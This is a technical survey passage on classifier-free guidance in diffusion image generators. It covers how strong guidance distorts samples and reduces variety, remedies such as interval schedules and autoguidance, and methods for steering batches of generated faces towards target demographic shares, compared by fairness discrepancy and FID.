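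The preference for that edge comes from the noisy levels, since without noise every point in the square belongs to the class with certainty. A noisy point between the squares could have come from either, and the further right it is, the more likely it came from the right-hand one. The classifier's gradient therefore points away from the other class, and a large guidance scale keeps pushing samples in that direction after they have reached their own square.

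Chidambaram and colleagues prove this in one dimension, with exact scores and a deterministic sampler. For two classes on separate intervals, almost every sample lands close to the far end of the target interval once the scale is large enough. For two Gaussian groups centred at −1 and 1 there is no far end, and almost every sample lands beyond $\sqrt{s-1}$, which grows without limit. (They write $w$ for $s-1$.)

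With more than two classes, the drift depends on where a class lies. *Angle Domain Guidance* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) proves that guidance pushes samples outwards for a "surface class", whose centre is at an outer corner of the set of class centres. In one dimension with two classes, both are surface classes. The result doesn't cover a class that lies in the middle of the others.

### Leaving the data altogether

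Networks estimate the score with some error, and Chidambaram and colleagues show that a large guidance scale can turn a tiny error into a ruined sample. Under strong guidance, a sample first overshoots the far edge of its class, then returns as the noise falls. During the overshoot, it passes through regions where noisy training images almost never occur, so the network can be badly wrong there with little effect on its training loss.

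In their construction, the conditional and unconditional networks are both exact up to some point $R$, and beyond it both give a score of $-x$. The deterministic sampler moves $x$ at a rate equal to $x$ plus the guided score. Beyond $R$, this is

$$x + s(-x) + (1-s)(-x) = 0,$$

so the sample stops moving and never gets back to the data. However small the average error of the networks, there is a scale at which this happens to nearly every sample.

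The theorem doesn't establish the guidance scale at which the trouble starts in practice. For classes on the intervals from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, the proof leaves the stranded samples at $\ln(s-1)/32$, which is outside the data only if $s$ exceeds about $6\times10^{27}$. Chidambaram and colleagues say they made no effort to find the smallest scale for which their guarantees hold. I would take the theorem as evidence for the mechanism and use experiments to find the threshold.

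Their own experiments suggest two rules of thumb. On handwritten digits, the best-looking scale they tried was $s=4$, which was also the largest at which the average path did not overshoot and return. On ImageNet the overshoot never appeared, even at $s=25$, so they checked whether the sampler produced pixel values outside the valid range of 0 to 255 before clipping. The largest scale without any such pixels was $s=5$, which also looked best. They used Dhariwal and Nichol's unconditional generator with 25 DDIM steps and judged the images by eye, and they call the result a minimal demonstration.

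### An exact answer for two modes

A prompt usually allows for several kinds of image, such as a fox facing left or a fox facing right. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for how guidance changes the distribution of these images under a deterministic sampler. It models the conditional distribution as a mixture of Gaussians and the unconditional one as a single Gaussian, a deliberate simplification that reflects how much cruder the images from unconditional networks are.

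Take a conditional distribution with two equally common modes, $N(-3,1)$ and $N(3,1)$, and an unconditional distribution $N(0,1)$. The guided density is

$$p_s(x)=W_s(x)\cdot\tfrac12\big[N(x;\,-3s,\,s)+N(x;\,3s,\,s)\big],$$

$$W_s(x)=\sqrt{s}\,\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{s-1}{2}\,\big[\Phi^{-1}(F_s(x))\big]^2\Big).$$

Here $F_s(x)$ is the share of the bracketed mixture below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. In this convention, $s=1$ is ordinary conditional sampling, where $W_1=1$ everywhere and the formula returns the original mixture.

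At $s=3$, the bracket moves the centres from −3 and 3 to −9 and 9 and triples the variance, giving a standard deviation of $\sqrt3$, or about 1.73. This exaggerates whatever distinguishes a mode from the average, an effect Pfrommer and colleagues call magnification. The factor $W_3$ then reweights the points around each centre.

| Point | $F_3(x)$ | $W_3(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 7.27 (one standard deviation inward) | 0.579 | 1.66 |
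| 9 (the centre) | 0.750 | 1.10 |
| 10.73 (one standard deviation outward) | 0.921 | 0.24 |

The inward point gets about seven times the weight of the outward one. As a result, half of the right-hand samples fall below about 8.1, and the middle 68% lie between 6.7 and 9.4. The tilted distribution for the same two inputs is almost exactly an equal mixture of $N(-9,1)$ and $N(9,1)$, so the middle 68% of its right-hand samples lie between 8 and 10. The tilt therefore gives the right magnification in this example but does not reproduce the shift towards the middle.

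In higher dimensions, the weighting is greatest at the image that the sampler would make if it started from all zeros instead of random noise. Modes close to that image gain weight at the expense of the others. But the samples don't all collapse to a single image, because the weighting factor is never narrower than the spread of the original modes, however large the scale.

The formula requires every mode to have the same covariance as the unconditional distribution, which Pfrommer and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They tested its predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 klein base model, and ImageNet transformers they trained themselves. They generated 10,000 images for each prompt or class at each guidance scale. Stronger guidance pushed clusters of images outward along the predicted directions and had no net effect along random ones. The clusters also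 leaned inward, as predicted.

To study the collapse, they chose FLUX.2 prompts whose images split almost evenly between two options at $s=1$, such as a subject facing left or right. At each scale, they made 512 images from the same starting noises, and a vision-language model labelled them. The option in the zero-noise image became more common as $s$ rose to 12, but the other option still appeared. Starting from exact zeros gave damaged images, so they made the zero-noise image by removing only the coarse, low-frequency part of the noise. The main figure shows the five prompts with the largest shifts, so it doesn't show the size of a typical shift. The mechanism isn't specific to left and right, so it could also shift the balance between men and women.

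Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, drop the Gaussian assumptions, but their answer is harder to compute. Deterministic guidance samples from the tilted distribution multiplied by

$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\,s(s-1)\int g(t)^2\,\big\|\nabla\log p_t(x_t\mid y)-\nabla\log p_t(x_t)\big\|^2\,dt\Big),$$

where the integral follows the sample's path through the noise levels and $g(t)$ is the rate at which noise enters. The factor penalises any image whose path crosses regions where the conditional and unconditional scores disagree. It disappears at $s=0$ and $s=1$.

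They checked the formula on ten points spaced evenly around a circle, where the condition makes four neighbouring points twice as likely as the other six. Tilting would keep those four points equally common at every scale. In 200,000 guided samples, however, the rarest of the four was 67% as common as the most common one at $s=3$, 37% at $s=5$ and 10% at $s=9$. The two outer points of the four nearly disappeared. The measured shares differed from the formula's predictions by no more than about two percentage points in total.

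### The same trade-off in text-to-image models

Jiang and Ma also tested a range of guidance scales on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using captions from a standard photo collection. They used CLIP to score how well images matched their prompts, and ImageReward, a network trained to predict which images people prefer. The Vendi score measures variety as the effective number of different images, here out of 16 generated from the same prompt.

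| Scale $s$ | Prompt match | ImageReward | Colour saturation | FID | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.15 | −0.50 | 0.21 | 74.4 | 6.54 |
| 7 | 31.29 | −0.10 | 0.26 | 67.7 | 5.40 |
| 11 | 31.38 | −0.03 | 0.32 | 68.7 | 5.18 |
| 15 | 31.29 | −0.06 | 0.38 | 71.6 | 5.27 |
| 19 | 31.01 | −0.18 | 0.43 | 74.9 | 5.43 |
| 23 | 30.64 | −0.33 | 0.47 | 82.3 | 5.67 |

The FID values are high partly because they come from only 1,000 images, with 8 function evaluations per image, so they are useful only for comparisons within the table. The best scale is 7 by FID, 11 by prompt match and ImageReward, and 3 by variety. Real photographs score 30.57 on prompt match, lower than the generated images at most scales, which probably means that guidance exaggerates what the caption mentions.

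The Vendi score starts rising again after $s=11$, but Jiang and Ma warn against reading this as a recovery of variety. Distorted colours and broken shapes also make images differ from one another. Choosing the guidance scale by a variety score alone could therefore select one that produces badly distorted images.

*Initialization is Half the Battle*, a 2026 paper on choosing the starting noise, reports the same loss of variety on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Recall and the Vendi score fell as the guidance scale rose from 3.5 to 7.5. Choosing more varied starting noise raised both at every scale tested, but they still fell as guidance got stronger.

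### Guiding only at middle noise levels

The simplest remedy is to switch guidance off for part of the process. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) argues that guidance is harmful at high noise levels, has little effect at low ones, and helps only in between. In a one-dimensional example with exact scores, applying guidance at $s=6$ at every noise level almost eliminated one of two modes. Turning it off at high noise levels restored the mode.

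Guidance could only do harm in that example, because the networks were perfect and plain conditional sampling was already correct. On real generators, guidance also compensates for errors in the networks, and the aim is to keep that benefit. On ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels, the largest model's FID fell from 1.81 with constant guidance to 1.40 with guidance at only 6 of the 32 steps, from $a_t\approx0.28$ to $a_t\approx0.97$. The best scale rose from 1.2 to 2.0, and the results became much less sensitive to its exact value. Most of the improvement came from recall, and precision changed little.

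For Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, they applied guidance at half of the sampling steps, with a scale of 16, and chose the interval by eye. Compositions stayed varied, colours looked more natural, and sampling was over 20% faster because the unconditional network ran less often. They also tried switching guidance on or off one step at a time. These tests consistently underestimated the harm from guidance, which suggests that it builds up over many steps.

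Outside the interval, the scale should drop to 1, not 0. If a classifier is steering an unconditional generator, a scale of 0 would remove the attribute from the target for those steps, and coarse attributes often take shape during the high-noise steps. If the generator is class-conditional, the added classifier's scale can drop to 0 because the generator is still conditioned on the label.

Others vary the scale continuously. Under the usual noise schedule, $g(t)^2$ is about 200 times larger at the high-noise end than at the low-noise end, so constant guidance puts most of its weight on the early steps. Jiang and Ma's schedule corrects for this and concentrates guidance in the middle. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 at an average scale of 23, it lowered FID from 82.3 to 74.5 and saturation from 0.47 to 0.33, the same as in real photographs. At $s=7$, FID was almost unchanged (67.9 against 67.7),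 but the Vendi score, which measures variety, was 5.71 instead of 5.40. So the schedule mainly preserves some variety and limits the damage when the scale is too high.

In the same tests, limiting guidance to an interval did badly, with an FID of 110.9 at the highest setting. This doesn't really contradict Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, because part of the benefit of an interval comes from using less guidance overall. Jiang and Ma gave every schedule the same total amount of guidance, so an average scale of 23 required a scale of nearly 38 inside the interval.

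A schedule can also be learned. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) trained schedules for four generators and balanced FID and agreement with the condition better than constant guidance did. In one case it reports, strong early guidance introduced a wrong structure that later steps never repaired.

### Guiding with a weaker model

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, replace the unconditional network in the guidance formula with a worse conditional one:

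$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{weak}}(x_t,t,y)+s\,\big[\epsilon_{\text{main}}(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon_{\text{weak}}(x_t,t,y)\big].$$

Autoguidance uses a weak network that is smaller than the main network and gets less training, one sixteenth as much in the example below. If the weak network makes the same kinds of mistakes as the main network, but larger ones, the difference between their outputs points away from those mistakes.

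Several papers have tested remedies on the same small ImageNet generator at 512 × 512 pixels, so their results are directly comparable. The last column is calculated like FID but with features from DINOv2, a newer image network.

| Method | FID | FID with DINOv2 features |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.56 | 68.6 |
| Constant classifier-free guidance | 2.23 | 52.3 |
| Guidance in an interval | 1.68 | 46.3 |
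| Guidance with a weaker model | 1.34 | 36.7 |

Guiding with a weaker model (autoguidance) scores better on both metrics, but an operator who downloads a finished generator may not have a weaker model to use. *Simpler Diffusion (SiD2)*, a 2024 paper on pixel-space generators, cites an FID of 1.2 for autoguidance against 1.4 for interval guidance on the largest model of the same family, but it reports that autoguidance was harder to tune and uses intervals instead. *In-situ Autoguidance*, from 2025, tries to avoid the need for a second model, but its method only matched the unguided generator on FID, at 2.57, and was clearly worse with DINOv2 features, at 90.1.

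A more basic limitation for ethical uses is that autoguidance does little to strengthen an attribute. Both networks receive the same label, so the difference between their outputs mostly reflects image quality. Autoguidance can improve images that already have the attribute, but an operator whose generator often produces images that don't match the prompt will still need ordinary guidance.

### Corrected and rotated updates

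Another group of remedies keeps the scale high and changes the update itself. In terms of denoised estimates, classifier-free guidance computes

$$\hat{x}_{\text{guided}}=\hat{x}_{\text{cond}}+(s-1)\,(\hat{x}_{\text{cond}}-\hat{x}_{\text{uncond}}).$$

Increasing $s$ moves the result further along a straight line, and its magnitude tends to grow. Jin and colleagues measured this on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which works on compressed images. Raising $s$ made the values in the compressed image larger, and larger values decoded into more saturated colours.

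Their method, angle domain guidance, rotates the conditional estimate away from the unconditional one instead of stretching it. The rotation is the angle between the two estimates multiplied by $s-1$, capped at 60 degrees. The result can be at most $\sqrt2$ times as long as the conditional estimate. Without the cap, FID at $s=8$ was 28.6 instead of 16.7.

They compared it with two earlier corrections. APG (adaptive projected guidance) shrinks the part of the update that is parallel to the conditional estimate. CFG++ uses the guided prediction to compute the denoised estimate, but adds back the noise from the unconditional prediction. Each cell in the table below gives ImageReward, then FID.

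| Method | $s=2$ | $s=6$ | $s=10$ | $s=15$ | Best over all scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 0.71 / 17.5 | 0.59 / 17.1 | −0.14 / 17.7 | −0.66 / 20.3 | 0.84 / 16.6 |
| CFG++ | 0.57 / 17.1 | −0.98 / 19.8 | −1.51 / 21.4 | −1.68 / 22.6 | 0.57 / 17.1 |
| APG | 0.65 / 17.5 | 0.96 / 16.9 | 0.94 / 16.4 | 0.69 / 16.1 | 0.97 / 16.1 |
| Angle domain guidance | 0.73 / 17.4 | 0.96 / 16.9 | 0.97 / 16.6 | 0.94 / 16.8 | 0.97 / 16.6 |

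Ordinary guidance gets much worse above $s=6$, while APG and angle domain guidance barely get worse. The differences are small when each method uses its best scale. Angle domain guidance then has the same FID as ordinary guidance, and APG has a slightly better one. The $s=15$ result for CFG++ isn't a fair comparison, because CFG++ has its own scale, which should be at most 1, and the conversion that Jin and colleagues used sets it to 1.2. The comparison also doesn't measure variety separately, so images with natural colours at $s=15$ could still all look alike.

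### Aiming at the true tilt

If guidance doesn't sample from the tilted distribution, another method might. McDonald and Bartlett (2026), in *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models*, try to sample from it by changing the network's input instead of its output. Their method works for data whose values are all −1 or 1.

The single-number "image" from before shows how. When −1 and 1 are equally likely, the exact denoised estimate is $\tanh\!\big(\sqrt{a_t}\,x_t/(1-a_t)\big)$. Now tilt the data by $e^{\tau x}$, which favours 1 for positive $\tau$. The estimate becomes

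$$\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\sqrt{a_t}\,x_t}{1-a_t}+\tau\Big),$$

which is the original function at the shifted input $x_t+\tau(1-a_t)/\sqrt{a_t}$. The old network can therefore sample the new distribution exactly, without a classifier gradient, as long as it is accurate at the shifted input.

That condition is hard to meet. At $a_t=0.01$ and $\tau=1$, the shift is 9.9, so a noisy value of 0.5 becomes 10.4. Noisy values at this level rarely fall outside the range from -3 to 3, and the usual training includes nothing like 10.4. McDonald and Bartlett randomly rescale the data during training to cover such inputs, so their method can't be added to an existing generator. They tested it on a 12-variable physics model, Sudoku puzzles and handwritten digits, all far smaller than a photograph.

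Sampling exactly from the tilted distribution also might not give people what they like about guidance. When an attribute is clear in every clean image, tilting changes almost nothing, so an exact sampler would keep the variety but lose most of the extra sharpness that guidance adds. Exact sampling makes more sense when the tilt itself is the goal, for example, to make an outcome more likely by a known factor.

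### Running a scale sweep

Published optimal guidance strengths range from 1.2 for a recent ImageNet model to 16 for Stable Diffusion XL with a guidance interval, so there is no safe default. An operator could sweep the guidance strength on their own generator and prompts as follows.

1. Find out what the setting means. Check whether plain conditional sampling is 0 or 1, and whether the generator already takes the attribute as an input.
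2. Fix the prompts, the sampler, the number of steps and the starting noise. Choose perhaps six to eight scales, beginning with plain conditional sampling and ending well past the point where images look wrong.
3. At each scale, make one image for each of many prompts to measure quality, and at least 16 images for each of a smaller set of prompts to measure variety. For a first pass, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suggest calculating FID from 5,000 images instead of 50,000.
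4. Record precision and recall along with FID, and measure how often the attribute appears using a classifier that did no steering. Where possible, also count pixel values outside the valid range before clipping.
5. Pick the lowest scale that meets the requirement for the attribute. The scale with the best FID answers a different question.
6. If that scale costs too much variety, restrict guidance to an interval. Search for the upper noise limit first with the lower limit at zero, then raise the lower limit until quality suffers. The lower limit has only a weak effect, so there is no need to search over both at once.
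7. Repeat the sweep after changing the generator or the sampler.

People should also look at the images in a grid, with the same starting noise across each row and a different guidance scale in each column. With too little guidance, images are fuzzy, lack detail or mix classes. Too much guidance usually affects composition first, with different starting noises producing the same centred subject and pose against an increasingly simple background. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues describe these as a handful of templates for each prompt. Colours then become unnaturally strong and smooth shading breaks into flat bands. At still higher scales, textures wash out and object edges stop making sense. A single image can look excellent even when the set is repetitive, so checking variety requires comparing images made at the same scale from different starting noises.

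## Steering a batch towards a target share of each group

If an operator guides every picture of a doctor towards "woman" with a large guidance scale, nearly all the doctors will be women. Some smaller scale might produce an even split, but that scale would differ from prompt to prompt, and many images would end up partway between the two groups.

What the operator wants is a mixture. If $\alpha_k$ is the target share of group $k$, the target distribution is

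$$p^*(x)=\sum_k \alpha_k\,p(x\mid y=k).$$

One way to sample from the target distribution is to pick a group $k$ at random for each image, with probability $\alpha_k$, and then use ordinary guidance to steer the image towards that group. The random choice produces the target proportions. The other way is to generate a batch of images together, estimate each group's share of the batch at each step, and adjust the images until the shares match the target.

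(A single rule for every image can also work if the operator knows the generator's own shares. If 68% of its faces are women, weighting women by 50/68 and men by 50/32 gives an even split. But those shares change with the prompt, and none of the methods below works this way.)

Random assignment is simple and works even for a user who asks for one image, but it changes more images than necessary. Suppose again that 68% of the faces would be women without steering. Random assignment to an even split assigns half of the women to "man" and half of the men to "woman", so half of all images have to switch, when switching 18% would be enough.

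Some of those switches are hard to make. Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, sorted generated female faces into four groups by their distance from a gender classifier's decision boundary and steered them all towards "man". Faces near the boundary changed easily, while faces far from it came out distorted.

### Fairness discrepancy

Most papers on this problem report the fairness discrepancy (FD), the distance between the target shares and the shares that a classifier finds in the generated images:

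$$\text{FD}=\Big\|\,\alpha-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y(x_i)\Big\|_2.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the list of target shares and $\hat y(x_i)$ is the classifier's list of probabilities for image $i$. With two groups, the FD is $\sqrt2$ times the gap between the actual share and the target. If 68% of a generator's images show women and the target is 50%, the FD is 0.25. An FD of 0.01 means a gap of 0.7 percentage points.

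Against an even target, the worst possible FD rises with the number of groups. A generator that draws only one group scores 0.71 with two groups, 0.82 with three and 0.87 with four. An FD of 0.2 for gender is therefore not quite equivalent to an FD of 0.2 for race.

Papers also differ in what they average. Parihar and colleagues average the classifier's probabilities, as in the formula, so ten ambiguous faces, each with a probability of 0.5, get a perfect FD of zero, the same as five clear women and five clear men. Counting the most likely label for each image avoids giving ambiguous faces half a point each, but a batch of borderline faces could still split evenly by luck, so it's worth looking at the images whenever FD is low.

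### Choosing a group at random and asking for it in text

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, use random assignment without a classifier. Their method, Fair Diffusion, adds a term to the noise prediction of classifier-free guidance. This term moves the prediction towards one description, such as "female person", and away from another, such as "male person". A coin flip for each image determines which description the prediction moves towards. A fair coin targets an even split, and a biased coin targets another ratio, such as 70:30. A lookup table lists the prompts that should trigger the extra term, so the user doesn't have to ask for it. The generator makes a separate prediction for each description, so each step takes four passes instead of two.

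The main test covered more than 150 occupations on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 250 images for each. Friedrich and colleagues counted an occupation as balanced if a classifier found between 46% and 54% women. They split the occupations by whether women or men were more common in the training images, and the median share of women was within that range for both groups. Clothing and composition mostly stayed the same.

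Some individual occupations still fell outside the band. With 250 independent coin flips per occupation, about 18% of occupations would miss the band by chance even if the steering worked every time. Assigning each direction exactly 125 times, in random order, would remove that source of error.

### A gradient for the whole batch

In Parihar and colleagues' method, which images change depends on the batch. They train a linear classifier for each denoising step on the activations in h-space, the bottleneck of the U-Net. The training set has only 2,000 face photographs, and most of the labels come from another model. Training takes about eight minutes on one graphics card.

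During sampling, the classifier gives each image $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being, say, a woman. The average $\hat p$ over the batch estimates the current share. A loss $L$ measures how far $\hat p$ is from the target, and the sampler moves the activations to reduce it. For two groups and a linear classifier with weights $w_t$, the update works out as

$$h_i\leftarrow h_i-\gamma\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat p}\cdot\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{N}\;w_t,$$

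where $\gamma$ is the strength and $N$ is the batch size. This is a steering vector, $w_t$, with a strength that adjusts itself in two ways. The factor $\partial L/\partial\hat p$ shrinks to zero as the batch approaches the target, so the steering stops when the shares are right. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is largest for undecided images. A face with $p_i=0.5$ gets about 25 times the push of a face with $p_i=0.99$, so the borderline faces switch and the clear cases mostly stay as they are.

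On CelebA-HQ faces, the batch loss did better than random assignment with the same classifiers. Each cell gives FD, then FID.

| Method | Gender | Race | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.178 / 54.6 | 0.334 / 60.0 | 0.251 / 75.2 |
| Random assignment | 0.113 / 51.5 | 0.184 / 56.5 | 0.118 / 57.6 |
| Batch loss | 0.049 / 50.3 | 0.113 / 52.4 | 0.014 / 51.8 |

On Stable Diffusion, the batch loss's advantage over random assignment nearly disappeared. For pictures of doctors, FD was 0.021 with random assignment and 0.015 with the batch loss, and for firefighters it was 0.097 and 0.093. Parihar and colleagues also ran Fair Diffusion on those prompts, which gave an FD of 0.035 for doctors, worse than both methods, and 0.036 for firefighters, better than both.

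Skewed targets were harder to reach. With a target of 20% women and 80% men, the batch loss lowered FD from 0.478 to 0.168, which left the batch about 12 percentage points off target. With a target of 10% white and 90% Black faces, it was still about 23 points off.

The batch also has to be large enough. For gender, FD was 0.108 with batches of 2, 0.062 with 10 and 0.046 with 100, and larger batches didn't improve it further. FID was about 60 with batches of 2 and about 50 with most larger ones. With a batch of one, the loss would push the single face towards being half woman and half man. A service that makes one picture per request would therefore need to assign groups at random or keep a running count across requests.

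A batch loss that converts only the borderline cases adds men who started as borderline women, and they may differ in age, hair or expression from the men the generator would otherwise draw. With exact networks, random assignment avoids this because it samples from the generator's full distribution of men. FD can't detect the difference, and FID would detect it only partly.

### Filling quotas

d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, combine explicit assignment with the idea of changing the easiest images. Each image gets a definite group, but the sampler picks the groups to suit the images.

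The method first scores how close each half-formed image is to each group. It uses SigLIP 2, a model that embeds images and text in a shared space, as CLIP does. The difference between the embeddings of "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man" gives a direction $\Delta$, and an image's score is the component of its embedding along $\Delta$.

SigLIP 2 is designed for clean images, so d'Audiffret and colleagues train a small adapter network to predict the final image's embedding from the generator's internal activations. At high noise, the adapter predicts an average of the embeddings of the possible clean images, each of which is sharp, unlike the denoised estimate. In a test on eyeglasses with equal guidance weight, FD fell from 0.614 to 0.320 with the adapter and to 0.573 with the denoised estimate. The two methods performed about equally well on gender.

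Training the adapter takes 4 hours for the CelebA-HQ generator and 11 hours for Stable Diffusion, which also needs 6 hours to generate the training images. The training uses no attribute labels, and one adapter works for every attribute an operator can describe in a sentence.

For a batch of six images, a target of one half means a quota of three women and three men. A positive score means the image is closer to "woman".

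| Image | Score $a_i$ | Likely result without steering | Assigned group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | woman | woman |
| B | 0.22 | woman | woman |
| C | 0.15 | woman | woman |
| D | 0.08 | woman | man |
| E | 0.03 | woman | man |
| F | −0.12 | man | man |

The assignment maximises $\sum_i s_i a_i$, where $s_i$ is $+1$ for an image assigned to "woman" and $-1$ for one assigned to "man". Here the total is $0.30+0.22+0.15-0.08-0.03+0.12=0.68$. Swapping A and E would lower it by $2\times(0.30-0.03)=0.54$. With two groups, ranking the images by $a_i$ and assigning the top ones to one group and the rest to the other always gives the best assignment. With more groups, the Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching procedure, finds the best assignment.

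Only D and E have to change. A random choice among the 20 ways to fill the quotas would change either two or four of the six images. Ten of the 20 change two, but only one changes the two easiest images. If the target were two-thirds women, the quota would be four women and only E would change.

The sampler then pushes each image towards its assigned group and repeats the ranking at the next step, so an image can switch groups if its score changes. In this batch, Parihar and colleagues' loss would push all six images towards "man", and would push D and E hardest. The quota method pushes three images towards each group.

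As a result, the quota method also pushes images that don't need changing. Image A already clearly shows a woman, but the sampler still pushes its score up, and the push doesn't weaken as the score rises. That may be why, in an example from d'Audiffret and colleagues, the fairness term alone made every face centred and front-facing.

A second term counters this by rewarding unusual images. It adds noise to the denoised estimate, denoises it again, and measures how far the predicted embedding moves. The embeddings of typical images barely move, so rewarding larger movements favours rarer images. In five runs on small CelebA faces, the term raised the Vendi score, a measure of variety, from 6.26 to 6.43 and lowered the gender FD from 0.031 to 0.006.

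### Optimising the whole trajectory

The methods so far steer at each step using a guess about the finished image. Luan and colleagues finish the images first and then work backwards. They add a small perturbation $u_t$ to every sampling step of every image and choose all the perturbations together to minimise

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat p\,\|\,\alpha\big)+\frac{\rho}{2}\int\|u_t\|^2\,dt.$$

The first term is the KL divergence between the batch's shares and the target. The second penalises large perturbations, which keeps the images close to what the generator would have made. The procedure repeats three stages:

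1. Generate the whole batch with the current perturbations, which start at zero.
2. Run the attribute classifier on the finished images, compute the loss, and trace its gradient back through all the sampling steps.
3. Shrink each old perturbation slightly and subtract a multiple of the gradient at that step.

The classifier only receives finished images, so it doesn't matter that it would fail on noisy or blurred ones. But sampling with steering takes roughly 30 to 40 times as much computation as sampling without it, because a backward pass through the generator takes two to three times as much as a forward pass, and the face experiments mostly used ten rounds.

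Luan and colleagues compared this with a step-by-step method that applies the same batch loss to the denoised estimates. The generator makes faces like those in FFHQ. Each cell gives FD, then FID.

| Target | Unsteered | Step by step | Whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, 1:1:1 | 0.25 / 50.7 | 0.18 / 114.8 | 0.028 / 48.6 |
| Gender, 1:1 | 0.052 / 50.7 | 0.047 / 78.0 | 0.009 / 48.4 |
| Race, 1:1:1:1 | 0.65 / 50.7 | 0.45 / 104.4 | 0.038 / 45.6 |
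| Gender, 2:8 | 0.37 / 48.6 | 0.33 / 129.6 | 0.017 / 46.5 |
| Race, 1:1:4:4 | 0.84 / 51.5 | 0.36 / 253.2 | 0.075 / 46.5 |

The step-by-step method severely degrades the images and still misses most of the targets. Optimising the trajectory gets close to every target, including skewed ones, and improves FID. However, the method optimises against the same classifier that measures FD, which makes the result look better than it is. Each single-attribute row is also based on only 960 images.

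The same approach can target combinations of attributes. Balancing each attribute separately isn't enough, since a batch of 50 young women and 50 old men is balanced for both gender and age but has no old women or young men. For all 24 combinations of age, gender and race, Luan and colleagues lowered FD from 0.308 to 0.061 with batches of 72, or three images per combination. Parihar and colleagues' batch loss lowered FD only from 0.768 to 0.408 for the eight combinations of gender, race and eyeglasses.

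### The methods compared on faces

d'Audiffret and colleagues ran three of the methods on the same CelebA-HQ generator, with 10,000 images per attribute. They included Score Guidance, a 2026 method by Tiwary, Verma and Prathosh that takes eight example images of each group and steers a share of the batch towards the generator's scores for those examples. Each cell gives FD, then FID against a balanced set of real photographs.

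| Method | Gender | Race | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.257 / 54.9 | 0.606 / 62.8 | 0.666 / 73.9 |
| Parihar and colleagues | 0.043 / 50.1 | 0.182 / 52.0 | 0.187 / 50.5 |
| Score Guidance | 0.001 / 64.7 | 0.012 / 65.4 | 0.075 / 66.8 |
| d'Audiffret and colleagues, strong | 0.008 / 50.7 | 0.008 / 58.2 | 0.065 / 59.8 |
| d'Audiffret and colleagues, weaker | 0.057 / 50.7 | 0.159 / 54.2 | 0.183 / 45.4 |

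For gender, the unsteered generator is about 18 percentage points away from an even split. The batch loss reduces this to 3 points, the strong quota setting to 0.6, and Score Guidance to less than 0.1. The difference between the last two is about 50 images in 10,000, from a single run, so it hardly matters. The more important difference is in FID, which was worse for the gender images with Score Guidance than without steering, even though the reference set is balanced and better balance should by itself lower FID. With only eight target examples per group, some loss of quality or variety is plausible.

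The quota method and the batch loss are closer in performance than the first column suggests. d'Audiffret and colleagues tuned their own weights for each attribute but ran the batch loss at its published strength, which its developers chose as a compromise between balance and quality. The weaker setting in the last row matches the batch loss on FD to make the comparison fair. At that setting, the batch loss has a slightly better FID for gender and race, while the quota method has a clearly better one for eyeglasses. Adding the term for unusual images lowers the quota method's gender FID to 48.7, which is better than the batch loss's.

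The quota method's advantage is mainly that it needs no labels, and less that its images are better. The figures also come from a paper that proposes one of the competing methods. That paper reports that its Score Guidance results differ from those in the original paper, probably because it used a different reference set for FID. In the paper that introduced the batch loss, FD for gender fell from 0.178 to 0.049, whereas the starting value here is 0.257. The two papers used different classifiers and ways of counting, so FD values are only comparable within one table.

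### The methods compared on Stable Diffusion

The second comparison used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and four prompts, asking for the face of a doctor, a firefighter, a nurse or a receptionist. The targets were even across two genders, three age bands and four racial groups. The competing methods included one that fine-tunes the generator with an attribute classifier. DiffLens uses labelled images to find the internal features that represent an attribute, then edits those features. ICM also uses labelled examples to locate the attribute inside the network. Li and colleagues' method, described earlier, learns a vector for each group from text prompts.

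| Method | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.564 / 120.1 | 0.752 / 120.1 | 0.558 / 120.1 |
| Parihar and colleagues | 0.222 / 151.7 | 0.506 / 147.7 | 0.544 / 126.9 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.305 / 129.4 | 0.052 / 113.8 | 0.175 / 128.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.050 / 161.5 | 0.746 / 161.5 | 0.198 / 161.5 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 / 112.8 | 0.049 / 99.2 | 0.401 / 119.9 |
| ICM | 0.087 / 122.1 | 0.133 / 114.9 | 0.266 / 116.9 |
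| d'Audiffret and colleagues | 0.200 / 113.8 | 0.206 / 110.6 | 0.195 / 114.7 |

Each cell again gives FD, then FID. Every other method uses attribute labels or a training run for that attribute. Most of them beat the quota method on some attributes, often by a lot, and do worse on others. DiffLens is excellent on gender and age but leaves much of the racial imbalance. Fine-tuning nearly balances gender but does almost nothing for age. The quota method has a moderate FD, near 0.20, on all three attributes. The other methods' numbers come from earlier papers that used the same protocol, and each configuration was run once.

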